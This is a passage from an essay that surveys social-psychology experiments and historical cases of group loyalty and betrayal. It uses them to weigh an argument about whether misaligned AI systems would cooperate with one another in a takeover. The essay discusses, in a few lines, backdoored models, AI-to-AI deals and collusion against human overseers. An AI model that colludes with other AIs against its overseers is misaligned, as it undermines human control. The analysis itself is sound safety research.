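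Yamagishi and Kiyonari found the same in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Participants cooperated more with a fellow member only if they believed the other player knew about the shared membership. In another version, where participants moved first and knew the other player would see their choice before responding, they cooperated equally with insiders and outsiders. Yamagishi and colleagues think the chance of a direct exchange meant participants didn't need to rely on vaguer expectations about the group.

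In these experiments, minimal-group favouritism looks more like an alliance than solidarity. Many participants stopped favouring their group when they could get nothing in return, or when nobody could tell that they belonged to it. If these participants are the right comparison, a misaligned model would have much less reason to help a staple-making AI that could not help it in return.

An exchange of this kind doesn't require its members to have a self-image. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, studied a computer model in which individuals play cooperation games within and between groups. Researchers had already shown that favouritism can result from a double standard, such as regarding helping an insider as good and helping an outsider as bad. Nakamura and Masuda found that favouritism also grows when each group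 shares information about reputations only among its own members. The individuals in their model need some record of who has behaved well and a way to pass it on.

### Favouritism when nothing can come back

Social identity researchers replied with cases in which people favoured insiders without an obvious return. Simpson studied the second player's choice in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. The second player knows that the first has cooperated, and nobody will respond to the second player's choice, so betrayal is safe and pays more. Second players still treated insiders better than outsiders. Yamagishi and Mifune pointed out that Simpson's players knew each other's groups, so they could still have worried about their reputation. Yamagishi and Mifune had designed their dictator game to remove that worry.

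Reputation doesn't explain everything either. Gaertner and Insko gave some participants sole control over the payments, so their own earnings didn't depend on anyone else. According to Durrheim and colleagues, men then stopped favouring their group but women continued. Neither theory predicts this difference. Stroebe, Lodewijkx and Spears later found that both dependence on others and the wish for a distinctive group affected people's choices.

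Some of the behaviour also looks more like goodwill than an exchange of favours. In experiments by Chen and Li, participants who could share money with someone who had less gave 47% more to insiders than to outsiders, and they were 19% more likely to reward an insider for good behaviour. They also tended to forgive insiders who treated them badly, which would be strange if they favoured insiders only to get favours back. But in other experiments, people punished selfish insiders more severely than selfish outsiders because they expected better of them.

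Everett and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues found an average difference of 0.42 standard deviations between the treatment of insiders and outsiders in games where players depended on each other, and 0.19 in games where they did not. An insider would therefore get better treatment than an outsider about 62% of the time in the first kind of game and 55% in the second. The smaller effect may still include some concern for reputation, so it doesn't measure group feeling alone, but it does show that a material return can't be the whole reason people favor insiders.

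Reciprocity explains ingroup favouritism less well outside minimal groups. In *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, Makimura and Yamagishi repeated the 1993 experiment with groups whose members had been interacting. These participants favoured their own group even when they did not depend on others' choices, and Makimura and Yamagishi judged that neither theory could explain the results. Nakagawa, Yokota and Nakanishi (2015) studied fans of the Hiroshima Toyo Carp baseball team. In *The theoretical validity of Social Identity Theory*, they note that most research on real groups had supported social identity theory and that evidence for bounded reciprocity was limited. Ockenfels and Werner found signs of both in a dictator game with university groups. Dictators generally gave more to members of their own group, and more still when the recipient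 knew that they belonged to the same group.

It may not be possible to separate the two explanations completely. Platow, Grace and Smithson found that merely dividing people into minimal groups made them feel that they depended on one another. So an experimenter may be unable to give people a shared category without also giving them expectations about its members. Durrheim and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to ask which cause is the real one. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, May 2026) describes the role of expected cooperation as still "elusive".

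For groups with nothing in common except a label, I would put most weight on expected reciprocity.

When people cannot expect anything in return, much of their favouritism towards their own group usually disappears, and what remains is small. Expected reciprocity is a weaker explanation for the loyalty between members who have real dealings with each other.

If favouritism is a habit, it should be strongest when people act quickly. Maeda and Hashimoto (2020), in *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, had members of minimal groups play a single prisoner's dilemma. Some decided by intuition, while others first had to think either empathically or rationally. Only the intuitive players clearly favoured their group. This is one experiment, but it matters for the backdoor case because a model there would presumably have time to think, and a habit that disappears on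 reflection would be unlikely to sustain a takeover.

### Norms, uncertainty and coalitions

Before he settled on self-image as the explanation, Tajfel thought that participants were following social norms. People arrive at an experiment believing they should be both loyal to their own side and fair, which would explain why the boys compromised between the two. On this account, people favour their group because they think that is what group members do.

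The priming results that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise fit this account, since reminders of loyalty and of equality push favouritism in opposite directions. Durrheim and colleagues let members of minimal groups interact over many rounds, and found that favouritism rose or fell depending on where the groups stood relative to each other at the start. They suggest that participants may have developed new norms as they interacted. The main weakness of the norm account is its flexibility. People have norms for almost everything, so researchers can explain any result afterwards unless they can say beforehand which norm participants will follow.

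Participants may also use the labels because the experimenter mentioned them, since people in ordinary conversation assume that others tell them things for a reason. If so, telling participants that the labels are there for a different task should reduce the bias. Blank (2004) tested this idea in *Conversation Logic Effects in the Minimal Group Paradigm* and describes the effect as "existent but weak", so it probably explains only a small part of the favouritism.

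According to Michael Hogg's uncertainty reduction theory, people dislike not knowing who they are or how to act, and belonging to a group helps because they can learn from it what people like them do. A minimal group experiment is a strange situation in which the label is almost the only guidance participants have. Grieve and Hogg tested this in 1999 by letting some participants practise the task first. Those who had practised felt less uncertain, identified less with their group and discriminated less. This limits how far the original findings generalise, since people in everyday life often know how to act.

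Other researchers trace favouritism to an evolved ability to keep track of alliances. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides argued in 2001 that our ancestors needed to know who would side with whom in a conflict, and that the mind picks up any visible sign that predicts this. They suggested that people notice race only because it serves as such a sign in some societies. To test this, they showed participants photographs of black and white men from two rival basketball teams, paired each photograph with a remark from an argument between the teams, and asked who had said what. People tend to confuse speakers they have put in the same category, so their mistakes show which categories they are using.

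When the players all wore the same colour, participants mostly confused men of the same race. When the teams wore different colours, participants confused teammates much more often and sorted the men less by race. In 2014, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby again found that information about alliances reduced sorting by race but not by sex. These experiments measure memory, so they don't show that people treated anyone better. They suggest that people may rely less on even a familiar category when it no longer predicts who is on whose side. On this view, a minimal group label works because the mind mistakes it for a sign of an alliance.

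### What each account requires

Each explanation requires something different of an agent, and predicts that favouritism will weaken in different circumstances.

| Account | What the agent needs | When favouritism should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Social identity theory | A self-image that includes the group, and a wish for the group to compare well | The agent doesn't identify with the group, or has no relevant group to compare it with |
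| Self-categorization theory | A self-image that can shift between "I" and "we" | A different category fits the situation better |
| Expected reciprocity | An expectation of return, and usually a reputation to protect | Nothing can come back, or nobody knows that the agent belongs |
| Norms | Observed norms about how members behave | The group's norm is fairness |
| Uncertainty reduction | A self-image, and discomfort at not knowing how to act | The agent knows the task well |
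| Coalition tracking | An evolved faculty for detecting alliances | The label no longer predicts who will side with whom |

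## When loyalty costs something

Favouring one's own group is easy when one loses nothing by it. Lane (2016), in *Discrimination in the laboratory*, pooled 441 results from 77 studies by economists and found significant discrimination between groups in roughly a third of cases. In the working-paper version, Lane (2015) also reports that discrimination was much stronger when participants divided money between two passive people, as the Bristol boys did, than in any other kind of decision. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence from people who could lose something by favouring their own side.

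Some people do give up earnings to work with a member of their own group. Hedegaard and Tyran (2014), in *The Price of Prejudice*, hired 162 teenagers in Copenhagen to stuff envelopes, without telling them the job was an experiment. Some had Danish-sounding names and others had Muslim-sounding names. In the first week they worked alone and earned a fixed amount per letter. Hedegaard and Tyran then phoned some of them to say that they would work in pairs the following week and share the earnings. These teenagers could choose between two days, with a different partner on each, and were told both partners' first names. In one version of the experiment they were also told how many letters each partner had prepared in the first week, and the partner from their own ethnic group was always the slower worker.

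Even so, 38% of the teenagers in that version chose the slower partner, which cost them about €5 on average, or 8% of their earnings for the second week. The teenagers who chose the faster partner would have given up more by choosing the slower one, about €8 on average. Hedegaard and Tyran estimate that a 10% rise in the price of discriminating makes people about 9% less likely to do it.

This is good evidence that people will pay to act on an ethnic preference, and that they do so less often as the price rises. It is weaker evidence of loyalty, because a teenager who expected to feel more at ease with someone similar may have been paying for a more pleasant 90 minutes, which benefits the teenager and not the group.

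### A condition for costly loyalty

A simple condition helps to separate the motives. A member supports the group's cause when

αG + r > c

Here G is what the other members gain from this person's help, and c is what the person loses by helping. The weight α is how much the person cares about a dollar for the others compared with a dollar of their own. The term r is whatever the person expects in return, including any punishment they avoid by helping.

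Suppose the worker with secure pay could strike for colleagues in another department. A successful strike would be worth $100,000 to them in total, but her joining raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, so G is $1,000. If her α is 0.2, their gain is worth $200 to her. She will join a one-day strike that costs her $150, but not a month-long strike that costs her $3,000. She would refuse the longer strike even if her α were 1, meaning she cared about her colleagues' money as much as her own.

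Now suppose that her colleagues would shun her for working through the strike, and that she would pay $2,900 to avoid this. The left side comes to $3,100, so she gives up the month's pay after all. She looks very loyal, but only $200 of her motive would remain if nobody could find out what she did. The other $2,900 is closer to an alliance than to solidarity.

Some of α also has nothing to do with the group, because most people care a little about strangers. A shared category matters only if it makes α higher for insiders than for outsiders. If r is zero, the category changes a person's decision only when the sacrifice is one they would make for an insider but not for an outsider.

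### Putting numbers on α

In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) estimated how much weight people give to each. They ran 36 sessions with 566 people, most of them University of Michigan students. They grouped some participants by whether they preferred Klee or Kandinsky, and others by having them draw a coloured slip from an envelope. In most of the sessions with groups, members spent ten minutes in an online chat helping each other work out who had painted two more pictures. Most participants also divided tokens between other people, as in the Bristol experiments. The control sessions had no groups.

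Everyone then played games in anonymous pairs, with 100 tokens worth a dollar. In some games player A moved first, but player B always made the final choice. Nobody learned the results until the end, so B could expect little in return and r was probably close to zero.

To describe B's choices, Chen and Li used a weighted average of the two players' payoffs:

B's utility = w × A's payoff + (1 − w) × B's payoff

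They let w differ between cases where B had more than A, which they call charity, and cases where B had less, which they call envy. When B was ahead, w was 0.474 if A was an insider and 0.323 if A was an outsider. The 47% increase in charity refers to this weight, not to the amount of money people gave away. When B was behind, w was −0.112 for outsiders, so B slightly disliked seeing them gain. For insiders it was −0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

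These weights convert easily into α. B should help when w × G is greater than (1 − w) × c, so α is w ÷ (1 − w). For a player who is ahead:

- α for an insider = 0.474 ÷ 0.526 ≈ 0.90
- α for an outsider = 0.323 ÷ 0.677 ≈ 0.48

If B's help would give A $4, B should be willing to pay up to about $3.60 if A is an insider and $1.90 if A is an outsider. A's group label changes B's decision only when helping costs between those two amounts.

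In the control sessions α was about 0.75, so dividing people into groups raised the weight on insiders a little and lowered the weight on outsiders rather more. Pairs from different groups also earned less than pairs in the control sessions, while pairs from the same group did not earn significantly more. By contrast, *In-group favoritism in cooperation* finds more broadly that favouritism comes mainly from kindness to insiders.

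The simplest games show how people responded to an actual price. In these, B alone chose whether to help A.

| Cost to B (tokens) | Gain to A (tokens) | Payoffs if B helps (A / B) | Helped an insider | Helped an outsider | Helped in control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 750 / 400 | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| 25 | 350 | 750 / 375 | 33% | 27% | 18% |
| 100 | 400 | 700 / 500 | 32% | 14% | 24% |
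| 100 | 400 | 600 / 600 | 66% | 38% | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 400 / 400 | 44% | 23% | 36% |

When B started level with A, a price of 25 cents cut the share who helped an insider from 70% to 33%. Who would finish ahead also mattered. In the two games where B could pay 100 tokens to give A 400, twice as many people helped an insider when both would finish equal as when the insider would finish ahead. People were fairly willing to share with an insider who had less, but much less willing to pay to put an insider above themselves, as anyone does when helping another party take power.

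The formula fits these choices only roughly. With an α of 0.48, most players should have paid 100 tokens to bring an outsider level with them, but only 38% did. The formula also averages over large differences between people. In each of these five games, about three quarters of players made the same choice for insiders and outsiders. *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences* (Kranton and Sanders, 2017) suggests that a person's general tendency to favour groups may explain bias better than the history or nature of the division.

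It is also unclear whether a bare label is enough to produce costly favouritism. Chen and Li conclude that it is. Assigning people to groups at random produced as much favouritism as grouping them by their taste in art, and the chat made people feel more attached to their group but changed their behaviour significantly in only one of 24 games. But only 32 people took part in the sessions without the chat or the token task, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

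Two earlier experiments that they review found weaker effects. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini gave players bare group labels in games where their own earnings were at stake, and found no significant difference in how often they cooperated with members of their own group and with outsiders. Eckel and Grossman concluded that "just being identified with a team is, alone, insufficient to overcome self-interest", though cooperation rose in their experiment when teams had first solved problems together. A bare label sometimes leads people to make small sacrifices, but not reliably.

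These weights also can't simply be applied to every member of a large category. If a person gave each of a million fellow members an α of 0.90, they would pay almost $900 to get each one a tenth of a cent, because the combined gain is $1,000. Hardly anyone would do this, so the weight people place on one partner in a game is probably a poor guide to the weight they place on everyone who shares a label.

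### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

Supporting one's own side in a conflict usually means harming the other side, which people may find attractive or unpleasant. The two-pool game that Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv designed in 2008 separates wanting to help one's own group from wanting to harm the other. Two groups of three played, and each player received ten tokens, each worth two units of money if kept. A token put into either pool instead paid one unit to every member of the player's own group, including the player, but one of the pools also took one unit from every member of the other group.

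A contributor gave up two units and got one back, so c was 1. The other two members gained a unit each, so G was 2. A player who doesn't expect others to reciprocate should contribute if α is above 0.5.

Players already strongly preferred the harmless pool to the harmful one. When group members could talk before playing, they contributed even more to the harmless pool, but not to the harmful one. In an older version of the game, players can help their group only through the harmful pool, and they do use it. This can look like hatred when they are mostly trying to help their own side.

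The condition for loyalty leaves out harm to outsiders, but a person who cares at all about outsiders will count that harm as an additional cost. Chen and Li's weights give a rough idea of how much this matters, though the weights come from different games. With an α of 0.90 for insiders, a token brings a benefit of 1.8 at a cost of 1, so the player contributes to the harmless pool. The harmful pool also takes three units from outsiders. At a weight of 0.48, this adds about 1.4 to the cost, and the total of 2.4 exceeds the benefit.

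Weisel and Böhm found in 2015 that people act on hostility toward another group more when they can do so by withholding help, especially when relations between the groups are already bad. Players who will not pay to hurt outsiders may still be willing to withhold help from them.

### Paying people to sell out

*Selling Out?* (White, Laird and Allen, 2014) is the most direct test of whether loyalty to a social category holds up against self-interest. The researchers paid Black American students to act against Barack Obama's re-election in 2012, when he won 93% of the Black vote, and varied whether other people would know. Black Americans share a long history and many political interests. If even their loyalty gives way to small payments, loyalty based only on a shared label is unlikely to hold up better.

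In the first experiment, 148 students at a historically Black university in Louisiana each had $100 to divide between the Obama and Romney campaigns. White and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group had no personal incentive. The second could earn $1 for themselves for every $10 they gave to Romney, up to $10. The third had the same offer but were told that the university newspaper would print their names and contributions. The students believed that the donations were real, though no money went to either campaign.

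| Condition | Students | Average to Obama | Gave all $100 to Romney |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 48 | $90 | At most 2% |
| Payment for giving to Romney | 50 | $68 | 22% |
| Same payment, with names in the newspaper | 50 | About $86 | 4% |

More than a fifth of the students gave up the cause completely for $10. The prospect of publication brought the average almost back to its level without payment, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Yet even without the threat of publication, 60% of the students offered the payment gave Obama more than half.

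An interviewer entered each student's decision into a website, so the second condition was not truly private. One of the two interviewers was Black, and the other said people usually assumed she was. Some students may have stayed loyal because they didn't want to disappoint the interviewer, so the 22% may be too low.

White and colleagues also asked students whether it was right to use words such as "sellout" for Black people who support white causes at the expense of Black ones. Students who thought it was at least sometimes right gave about the same in all three conditions. Among those who rejected such words, the average contribution fell from $93 to $56 when they could earn money, and rose to $86 when the newspaper would also report their choice. Students who cared a great deal about money still defected when their choice would be published. Students with a strong sense of linked fate,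 the belief that what happens to one's group will affect one's own life, also gave significantly less when they could earn money.

The second experiment tested whether it mattered who was watching. It involved 106 Black students at a mostly white university in the Midwest. Each received ten one-dollar bills and went into a room with one collection box per campaign. They could keep the money or donate it, and they were told that the project would add $10 to every dollar they gave.

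Students who went in alone gave Obama an average of $3.74 of their $10, and almost a third kept everything. Others went in with a stranger secretly working for the researchers. The stranger said he or she was giving everything to Obama, did so, and waited. When the stranger was white, students gave $4.45, which was not significantly more than they gave alone. When the stranger was Black, students gave $6.85, more than half gave all $10, and only three kept everything.

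A student who kept the money may still have cared a lot about other Black Americans. A dollar brought the campaign $11, but $11 hardly changes the chance of winning a presidential election. As with the striker, G was tiny even though the cause was important.

A third experiment, with 56 Black students, tested whether a fellow member's example could also weaken loyalty. The students could again earn $1 for every $10 they gave to Romney, but a Black student working for the researchers chose first. When that student gave everything to Obama, nearly all the participants' money went to Obama too. When that student took the payment and gave everything to Romney, participants still gave Obama more than $70 on average. White and colleagues think these participants concluded that nobody was monitoring them, not that the group now approved of defecting.

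### Separating care from expected return

In the first of these experiments, the payment reduced the average contribution by $22 and the newspaper restored $18 of it. By that measure, fear of exposure accounted for about four fifths of the resistance to the payment. α does not necessarily explain the rest. Only 5% of the students were Republicans, and most students presumably wanted Obama to win for reasons of their own. Some of what they gave in private therefore came from shared values, and would have gone to the same campaign even if they had felt no bond with other Black Americans.

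Care for insiders and expected return seem to contribute more evenly to ordinary favouritism. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* reports an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations without mutual dependence and 0.42 with it. If the two influences simply add up, care for insiders accounts for about 45% of the larger figure and expected return for about 55%.

Even the 45% may include some concern about what others will think. In *Beliefs and ingroup favoritism*, Ockenfels and Werner (2014) found less favouritism in their dictator game when the recipient did not know about the shared group. But knowing that both sides recognise the bond may make people care more as well as expect more. *Beyond Reciprocity* argues that common knowledge of a shared identity increases the value people place on trusting insiders for its own sake.

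Punishment can also make people loyal later. White and colleagues suggest that people internalise the pressure they grow up with, which would explain why students who approved of the word "sellout" stayed loyal without the threat of publication. Their loyalty would look like α in an experiment, even though it began as r.

These figures are too rough to separate people's motives precisely. A reasonable reading is that expecting something in return and avoiding punishment explain about half of people's ordinary favouritism when they depend on one another, and most of their loyalty to a cause when somebody offers to pay them to leave it. People also care about insiders, and this can decide a choice when helping requires little sacrifice or the helper is already better off. On this evidence, premise 2 is true for small sacrifices but doubtful for large ones, particularly if the members share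 only a label and nobody is watching.

We don't know how α changes with the stakes. If it stayed constant, someone who would give up $1 to bring insiders $2 would also give up $10,000 to bring them $20,000. These experiments cannot test that, because participants could give up at most a few dollars or euros, far less than strikers and soldiers have given up for their class or nation.

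## How often class, nation and ethnicity have overridden other interests

History can test premise 2 at higher stakes than laboratory experiments can. But members of the same class or nation share much more than a label, so when they stand together, the label may have had little to do with it. Failures of solidarity are easier to interpret, because if people with a great deal in common don't stand together when it requires sacrifice, people who share only a label are unlikely to.

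### Workers against the war

The Second International was a federation of socialist and labour parties founded in 1889. Its members believed that workers in different countries had more in common with each other than with their own rulers, and should refuse to fight each other for those rulers.

The socialist parties found it harder to agree on what refusing to fight would involve. According to *1907 the birth of socialism's great divide* (Riddell, 2007), French delegates to the International's 1907 congress at Stuttgart wanted every party to commit to mass strikes and insurrections if war threatened. The German socialists, led by August Bebel, replied that this would endanger their party's legal status and that nobody could fix tactics in advance. The congress settled on a promise to do everything possible to prevent war, by whatever means each party thought most effective. Delegates at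 Basel repeated the promise five years later in a manifesto that Marxists Internet Archive reprints as *To Prevent War* (1912). They wrote that workers "consider it a crime to shoot each other down" for the profit of capitalists and the ambition of dynasties.

Signing the manifesto required little sacrifice. It also warned governments that they could not start a war "without danger to themselves". *Marxists of Strict Observance* (Mulholland, 2015) cites several historians who think that some of the movement's threats were meant mainly to frighten governments into keeping the peace. When Italian socialists did call a general strike against their country's invasion of Libya in 1911, it lasted 24 hours and had little success.

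The Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) was the International's strongest member. 1914-1918-online's *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)* (2015) gives it about a million members in 1914 and 110 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament. At the end of July its leaders were still calling for protests against the war. On 3 August its deputies voted 78 to 14 in a private meeting in favour of supporting the loans that would pay for the war. The next day all of them, including the 14 who had been opposed, voted for the loans in public. The French socialists approved their own government's war credits on the same day.

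Hugo Haase, one of the SPD's two chairmen, had been among the 14. According to the editorial note to Haase's *Stellungnahme der SPD-Reichstagsfraktion* (1914), the German text of his speech, the majority still made him read out its reasons in parliament. In the English version, *The Socialists Support the War (August 4, 1914)*, Haase (1914) warns of a victory for "Russian despotism" and promises that "in the hour of danger, we are not deserting the Fatherland". He added that the party felt it was in accord with the International, which had always recognised a nation's right to defend itself.

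Opposition inside the party then grew with every vote:

| Internal SPD vote on war credits | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1914 | 78 | 14 | 15% |
| November 1914 | 82 | 17 | 17% |
| March 1915 | 77 | 23 | 23% |
| August 1915 | 72 | 36 | 33% |
| December 1915 | 66 | 44 | 40% |

Few of these dissenters were willing to break ranks in public. In December 1914, Karl Liebknecht became the first to vote against the loans in the Reichstag. A year later, 44 deputies opposed the loans in private, but only 20 did so in parliament. For a long time, many deputies put loyalty to their party above both their own judgement and the workers of other countries. They worked with their party colleagues every day, whereas most would never meet a French miner. The opponents formed a separate party in 1917, but the split did not follow the old division between radicals and moderates.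 Eduard Bernstein, the leading moderate thinker, joined the new party, while some pre-war radicals stayed with the majority.

### Why the pledge failed

Many of the International's left-wing critics thought its leaders had been nationalists all along. Lenin even accused them of taking bribes, such as government posts. The SPD did hope that supporting the war would win it the political recognition it had long lacked.

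Mulholland thinks that the socialists were trying to apply their principles in 1914, not abandoning them. Their doctrine had long allowed a nation to defend itself, and many of them distinguished between attackers and defenders and between progressive and reactionary states. But each party could sincerely see its own country as the one under attack. German socialists pointed to the Tsar, and French socialists to the German army. On this reading, the pledge had never applied to defensive wars, which is what each party thought its country was fighting.

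Francisco Herreros Vázquez, in *Confianza y cooperación*, offers a third explanation, that both parties wanted peace but neither could rely on the other. He models the votes of 4 August as a game in which each party votes without knowing whether the other is truly internationalist. An internationalist party most wants a joint vote against the war, which would be the first step towards coordinated strikes. But any party that votes no can expect its government to punish it, and a party that votes yes betrays its principles.

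To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose an internationalist party values a joint refusal at 10 points and every other outcome at 4. It loses 5 points from punishment if it votes no, and 2 points from lost self-respect if it votes yes.

| | The other party votes no | The other party votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote no | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Vote yes | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

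If the German party thinks the French will vote no with probability *p*, voting no is worth 5*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, or 6*p* − 1. Voting yes is worth 2 whatever the French do, so voting no is better only if *p* is above one half. Two parties that both want peace more than anything will still vote for the war if each thinks the other probably will.

There is some evidence for this account. A few days before the vote, the SPD sent Hermann Müller to Paris to seek French support for a joint refusal, which a party of committed nationalists would hardly have done. The danger of punishment was also real. After the demonstrations of late July, the Kaiser reportedly threatened to declare martial law and imprison the socialist leaders. Neither party had enough seats to block the credits, so a party that voted against them alone would have been punished without stopping them. But Herreros Vázquez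 admits that much of this evidence could point either way, since a party that meant to support the war might also have wanted to look as if it had tried to prevent it.

The three explanations differ on how much the deputies cared about foreign workers. If they were nationalists, they cared little, but if Herreros Vázquez is right, they may have cared a great deal and only lacked a way to assure each other of it. AIs might not have this problem if they could inspect each other's commitments, as in the deals Carlsmith discusses. Whichever explanation is best, a shared class did not produce joint action when it would have required sacrifice, even though class was a well-developed identity in 1914, with its own parties, newspapers, songs and a quarter of a century of international congresses.

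Socialists did not respond the same way everywhere. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Socialist Pacifism* (2018) notes that part of the Italian Socialist Party kept opposing the war even after Italy entered it in May 1915, though the party lost some of its most important members over the question. Italy had not been invaded, and its socialists had watched the war for nine months before they had to choose.

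### Revolutionary states at war with each other

Communist governments have gone to war with each other, although a shared ideology might be expected to unite people better than a shared class, because its followers have explicitly agreed on what they want. Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (2018), a study of nationalism first published in 1983, opens with two such wars. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, and China attacked Vietnam the following February. Anderson calls these the first wars between regimes whose revolutionary credentials were beyond doubt. He was struck that none of the three governments made more than a token effort to justify the bloodshed in Marxist terms.

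The fighting grew out of earlier armed clashes between Vietnamese and Cambodian revolutionaries, which Anderson says possibly went back to 1971, when both movements were still trying to win power. After April 1977 the Cambodians began raiding across the border, and the Vietnamese soon did the same. The two sides disputed their border even though they shared a doctrine and, for a time, enemies.

These governments had similar goals, since each wanted its own communist state to be secure. Similar goals of this kind can cause conflict, as when two farmers want water from the same stream. The wars are therefore a reason for caution about Carlsmith's suggestion that AIs might help each other because their values are alike.

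Communist governments did not always put their ideology last. China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to fight for North Korea in 1950, and both China and the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam during its war with the United States. Each also had its own reasons to help. China, for example, did not want an American army on its border. This makes it hard to classify the help as solidarity or self-interest. Anderson expected more wars between socialist states, and argued that only the presence of the Soviet army had prevented them in Eastern Europe. That prediction was never tested much. In a later preface to *Imagined Communities*, Anderson (2006) recalled being haunted by the prospect of such wars, and observed that half of the states had disappeared within twelve years.

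### Categories that outsiders named

Socialists had chosen to identify with the category they failed to act on, but in other cases that people call betrayals, the supposed traitors had never considered themselves members of the group.

When Hernán Cortés marched into central Mexico in 1519, the Mexica ruled the Aztec empire from their capital, Tenochtitlan. The army of Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that the Mexica had failed to conquer, fought the Spaniards for about two weeks and then joined them. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* describes this as a calculated decision by the Tlaxcalans, who saw a chance to bring down the Mexica and get the best outcome for themselves. Tenochtitlan fell in 1521 to an army made up mostly of indigenous soldiers. An archaeologist writing for Oxford University Press (2021) calls it a "blatant falsehood" that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the empire by themselves,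 and the historian Matthew Restall has also attacked this myth.

"Indian" was a Spanish word that the people it covered seldom used for themselves. They identified with their own city-state and its ruling families. A Tlaxcalan soldier helping Spain to conquer other peoples of Mexico in 1519 had no more reason to feel that he was betraying fellow Indians than a Frenchman fighting beside Ottoman troops against Spain had to feel that he was betraying fellow Europeans. Tlaxcala kept its separate identity under Spanish rule, and its coat of arms showed its own mountain and ruling families.

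The Tlaxcalans did not all agree. In the usual account, their commanding general, Xicotencatl the Younger, led the first attacks on the Spaniards and opposed them until his death. The anthropologist Ross Hassig, who examines this account, warns that the only eyewitness sources are Spanish and that most date from years later. Even if the story is true, it doesn't follow that Xicotencatl was loyal to indigenous people in general. He might have judged that the Spaniards were more dangerous to Tlaxcala than the Mexica were.

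Premise 4 fails in this situation. Ruthenis cites colonisers from rival nations who united against native tribes, but the people they invaded also had rivals, and many of those rivals saw no larger group that included them both.

The Maroons of Jamaica, who had escaped from slavery or descended from people who had, are a harder case. They lived in free communities in the island's mountains. After years of war, the British made peace in March 1739 with the Maroons led by Captain Cudjoe. Under the treaty, which the University of New Brunswick has published in full with the law that confirmed it, the British recognised Cudjoe's people as free for ever and gave them 1,500 acres of land. In return, Cudjoe promised to "take, kill, suppress or destroy" all other rebels unless they accepted the same terms, and to send back any enslaved person who ran away and fell into his hands. The law set a reward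 of ten shillings for each runaway. The National Library of Jamaica's *The Jamaican Maroons* concludes that this treaty and a similar one with another group of Maroons removed a major obstacle to slavery in the colony.

In the treaty, Cudjoe protected runaways who already lived among his people, but not those who fled later. The treaty's promise of freedom excluded people who had joined the Maroons within the previous two years, and it offered them a pardon if they went back to their owners. But if they did not want to go, they could stay under Cudjoe's command. A man who had fled a plantation the year before the treaty could therefore stay, while a man who fled the year after would be sent back for ten shillings, even though they had the same skin colour, the same history and quite possibly the same owner.

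People also betrayed the Maroons. The same law freed three enslaved men whom the Maroons had captured, but who then deserted and guided a party to one of the Maroon towns. It also freed two women, Venus and Affiba, who had left the Maroons and told colonial officers how to take Maroon settlements. All five got their freedom by helping the British against other Africans and their descendants, and the public treasury paid their owners 30 or 40 pounds each.

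The Maroons were less committed to this bargain than the treaty's wording suggests. In *After the treaties*, Sivapragasam (2018) finds that they were often inefficient hunters of runaways and that the Maroon towns were divided among themselves. In 1795 the largest town, Trelawny Town, went to war with the colony again, and Maroons helped runaways escape during the war. Some of them may always have felt uneasy about the hunting. They may also have wanted allies once the peace had broken down, in which case they were again following their interests.

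By 1739, "enslaved African" was a category with enormous practical consequences, unlike "Indian" in 1519. The law applied it to everyone held on the plantations, whatever their first language, and they could all expect the same treatment. They therefore had good reason to act together, and small groups of them repeatedly did. But many had been born in African societies that had little to do with each other or had fought each other, and the people who bought them had created the category. The group that mattered most to the Maroons of 1739 was the community that had kept them alive in the mountains.

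### When domination does unite people

Fifty years later, enslaved people on a neighbouring island made the same category the basis of a revolution. Roughly half a million people lived in slavery in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. Many had been born in Africa and spoke different languages. In August 1791 those in the north rose against the planters, and by 1804 they and their allies had forced the abolition of slavery, defeated an army sent by Napoleon and founded the independent state of Haiti. A terrible number of people died. This is probably the clearest case in history of people who were first grouped together by their oppressors and later fought as that group.

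Their unity was not automatic, though. The colony's free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves, first fought for their own equality with whites. Toussaint Louverture, who became the revolution's leading general, served the king of Spain before he joined the French republic in 1794. He later fought a civil war against André Rigaud, whose support came largely from free people of colour in the south. When Napoleon's army landed in 1802, several black generals, including Jean-Jacques Dessalines, eventually joined it and helped hunt down the remaining rebels. They changed sides again that autumn, once it was obvious that France intended to restore slavery.

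Black and mixed-race commanders therefore fought together most effectively when nearly all of them faced the same threat. Freedom was worth more to each of them than anything France could offer, so loyalty to the group mostly matched their interests and did not have to override them. Solidarity could still have played a part, because any one man could have hidden in the hills, left the fighting to others, and still gained his freedom without risking his life. Tens of thousands fought anyway, and their expectations of victory can't fully explain why.

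Haiti's 1805 constitution abolished distinctions of colour among citizens by redefining "black" to include all Haitians, even some Germans and Poles who had settled there. Within two years, however, the country had split into a northern and a southern state with rival rulers. Divisions that the common enemy had overshadowed returned once that enemy was gone.

### Dying for strangers

The nation is the strongest candidate for a large category that can get people to act against their own interests. Anderson defines a nation as an "imagined" community because its members will never meet most of the others, "yet in the minds of each lives the image of their communion". He thinks the central puzzle about nationalism is why so many millions of people, over two centuries, have been willing to die for their nations.

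Most armies in the First World War relied on conscription, and a conscript may go to the front only to avoid prison. Britain is a more informative case because it had no conscription until 1916, by which time about two and a half million men had volunteered. They included many of the workers who, according to the Basel manifesto, would regard shooting their fellow workers as a crime.

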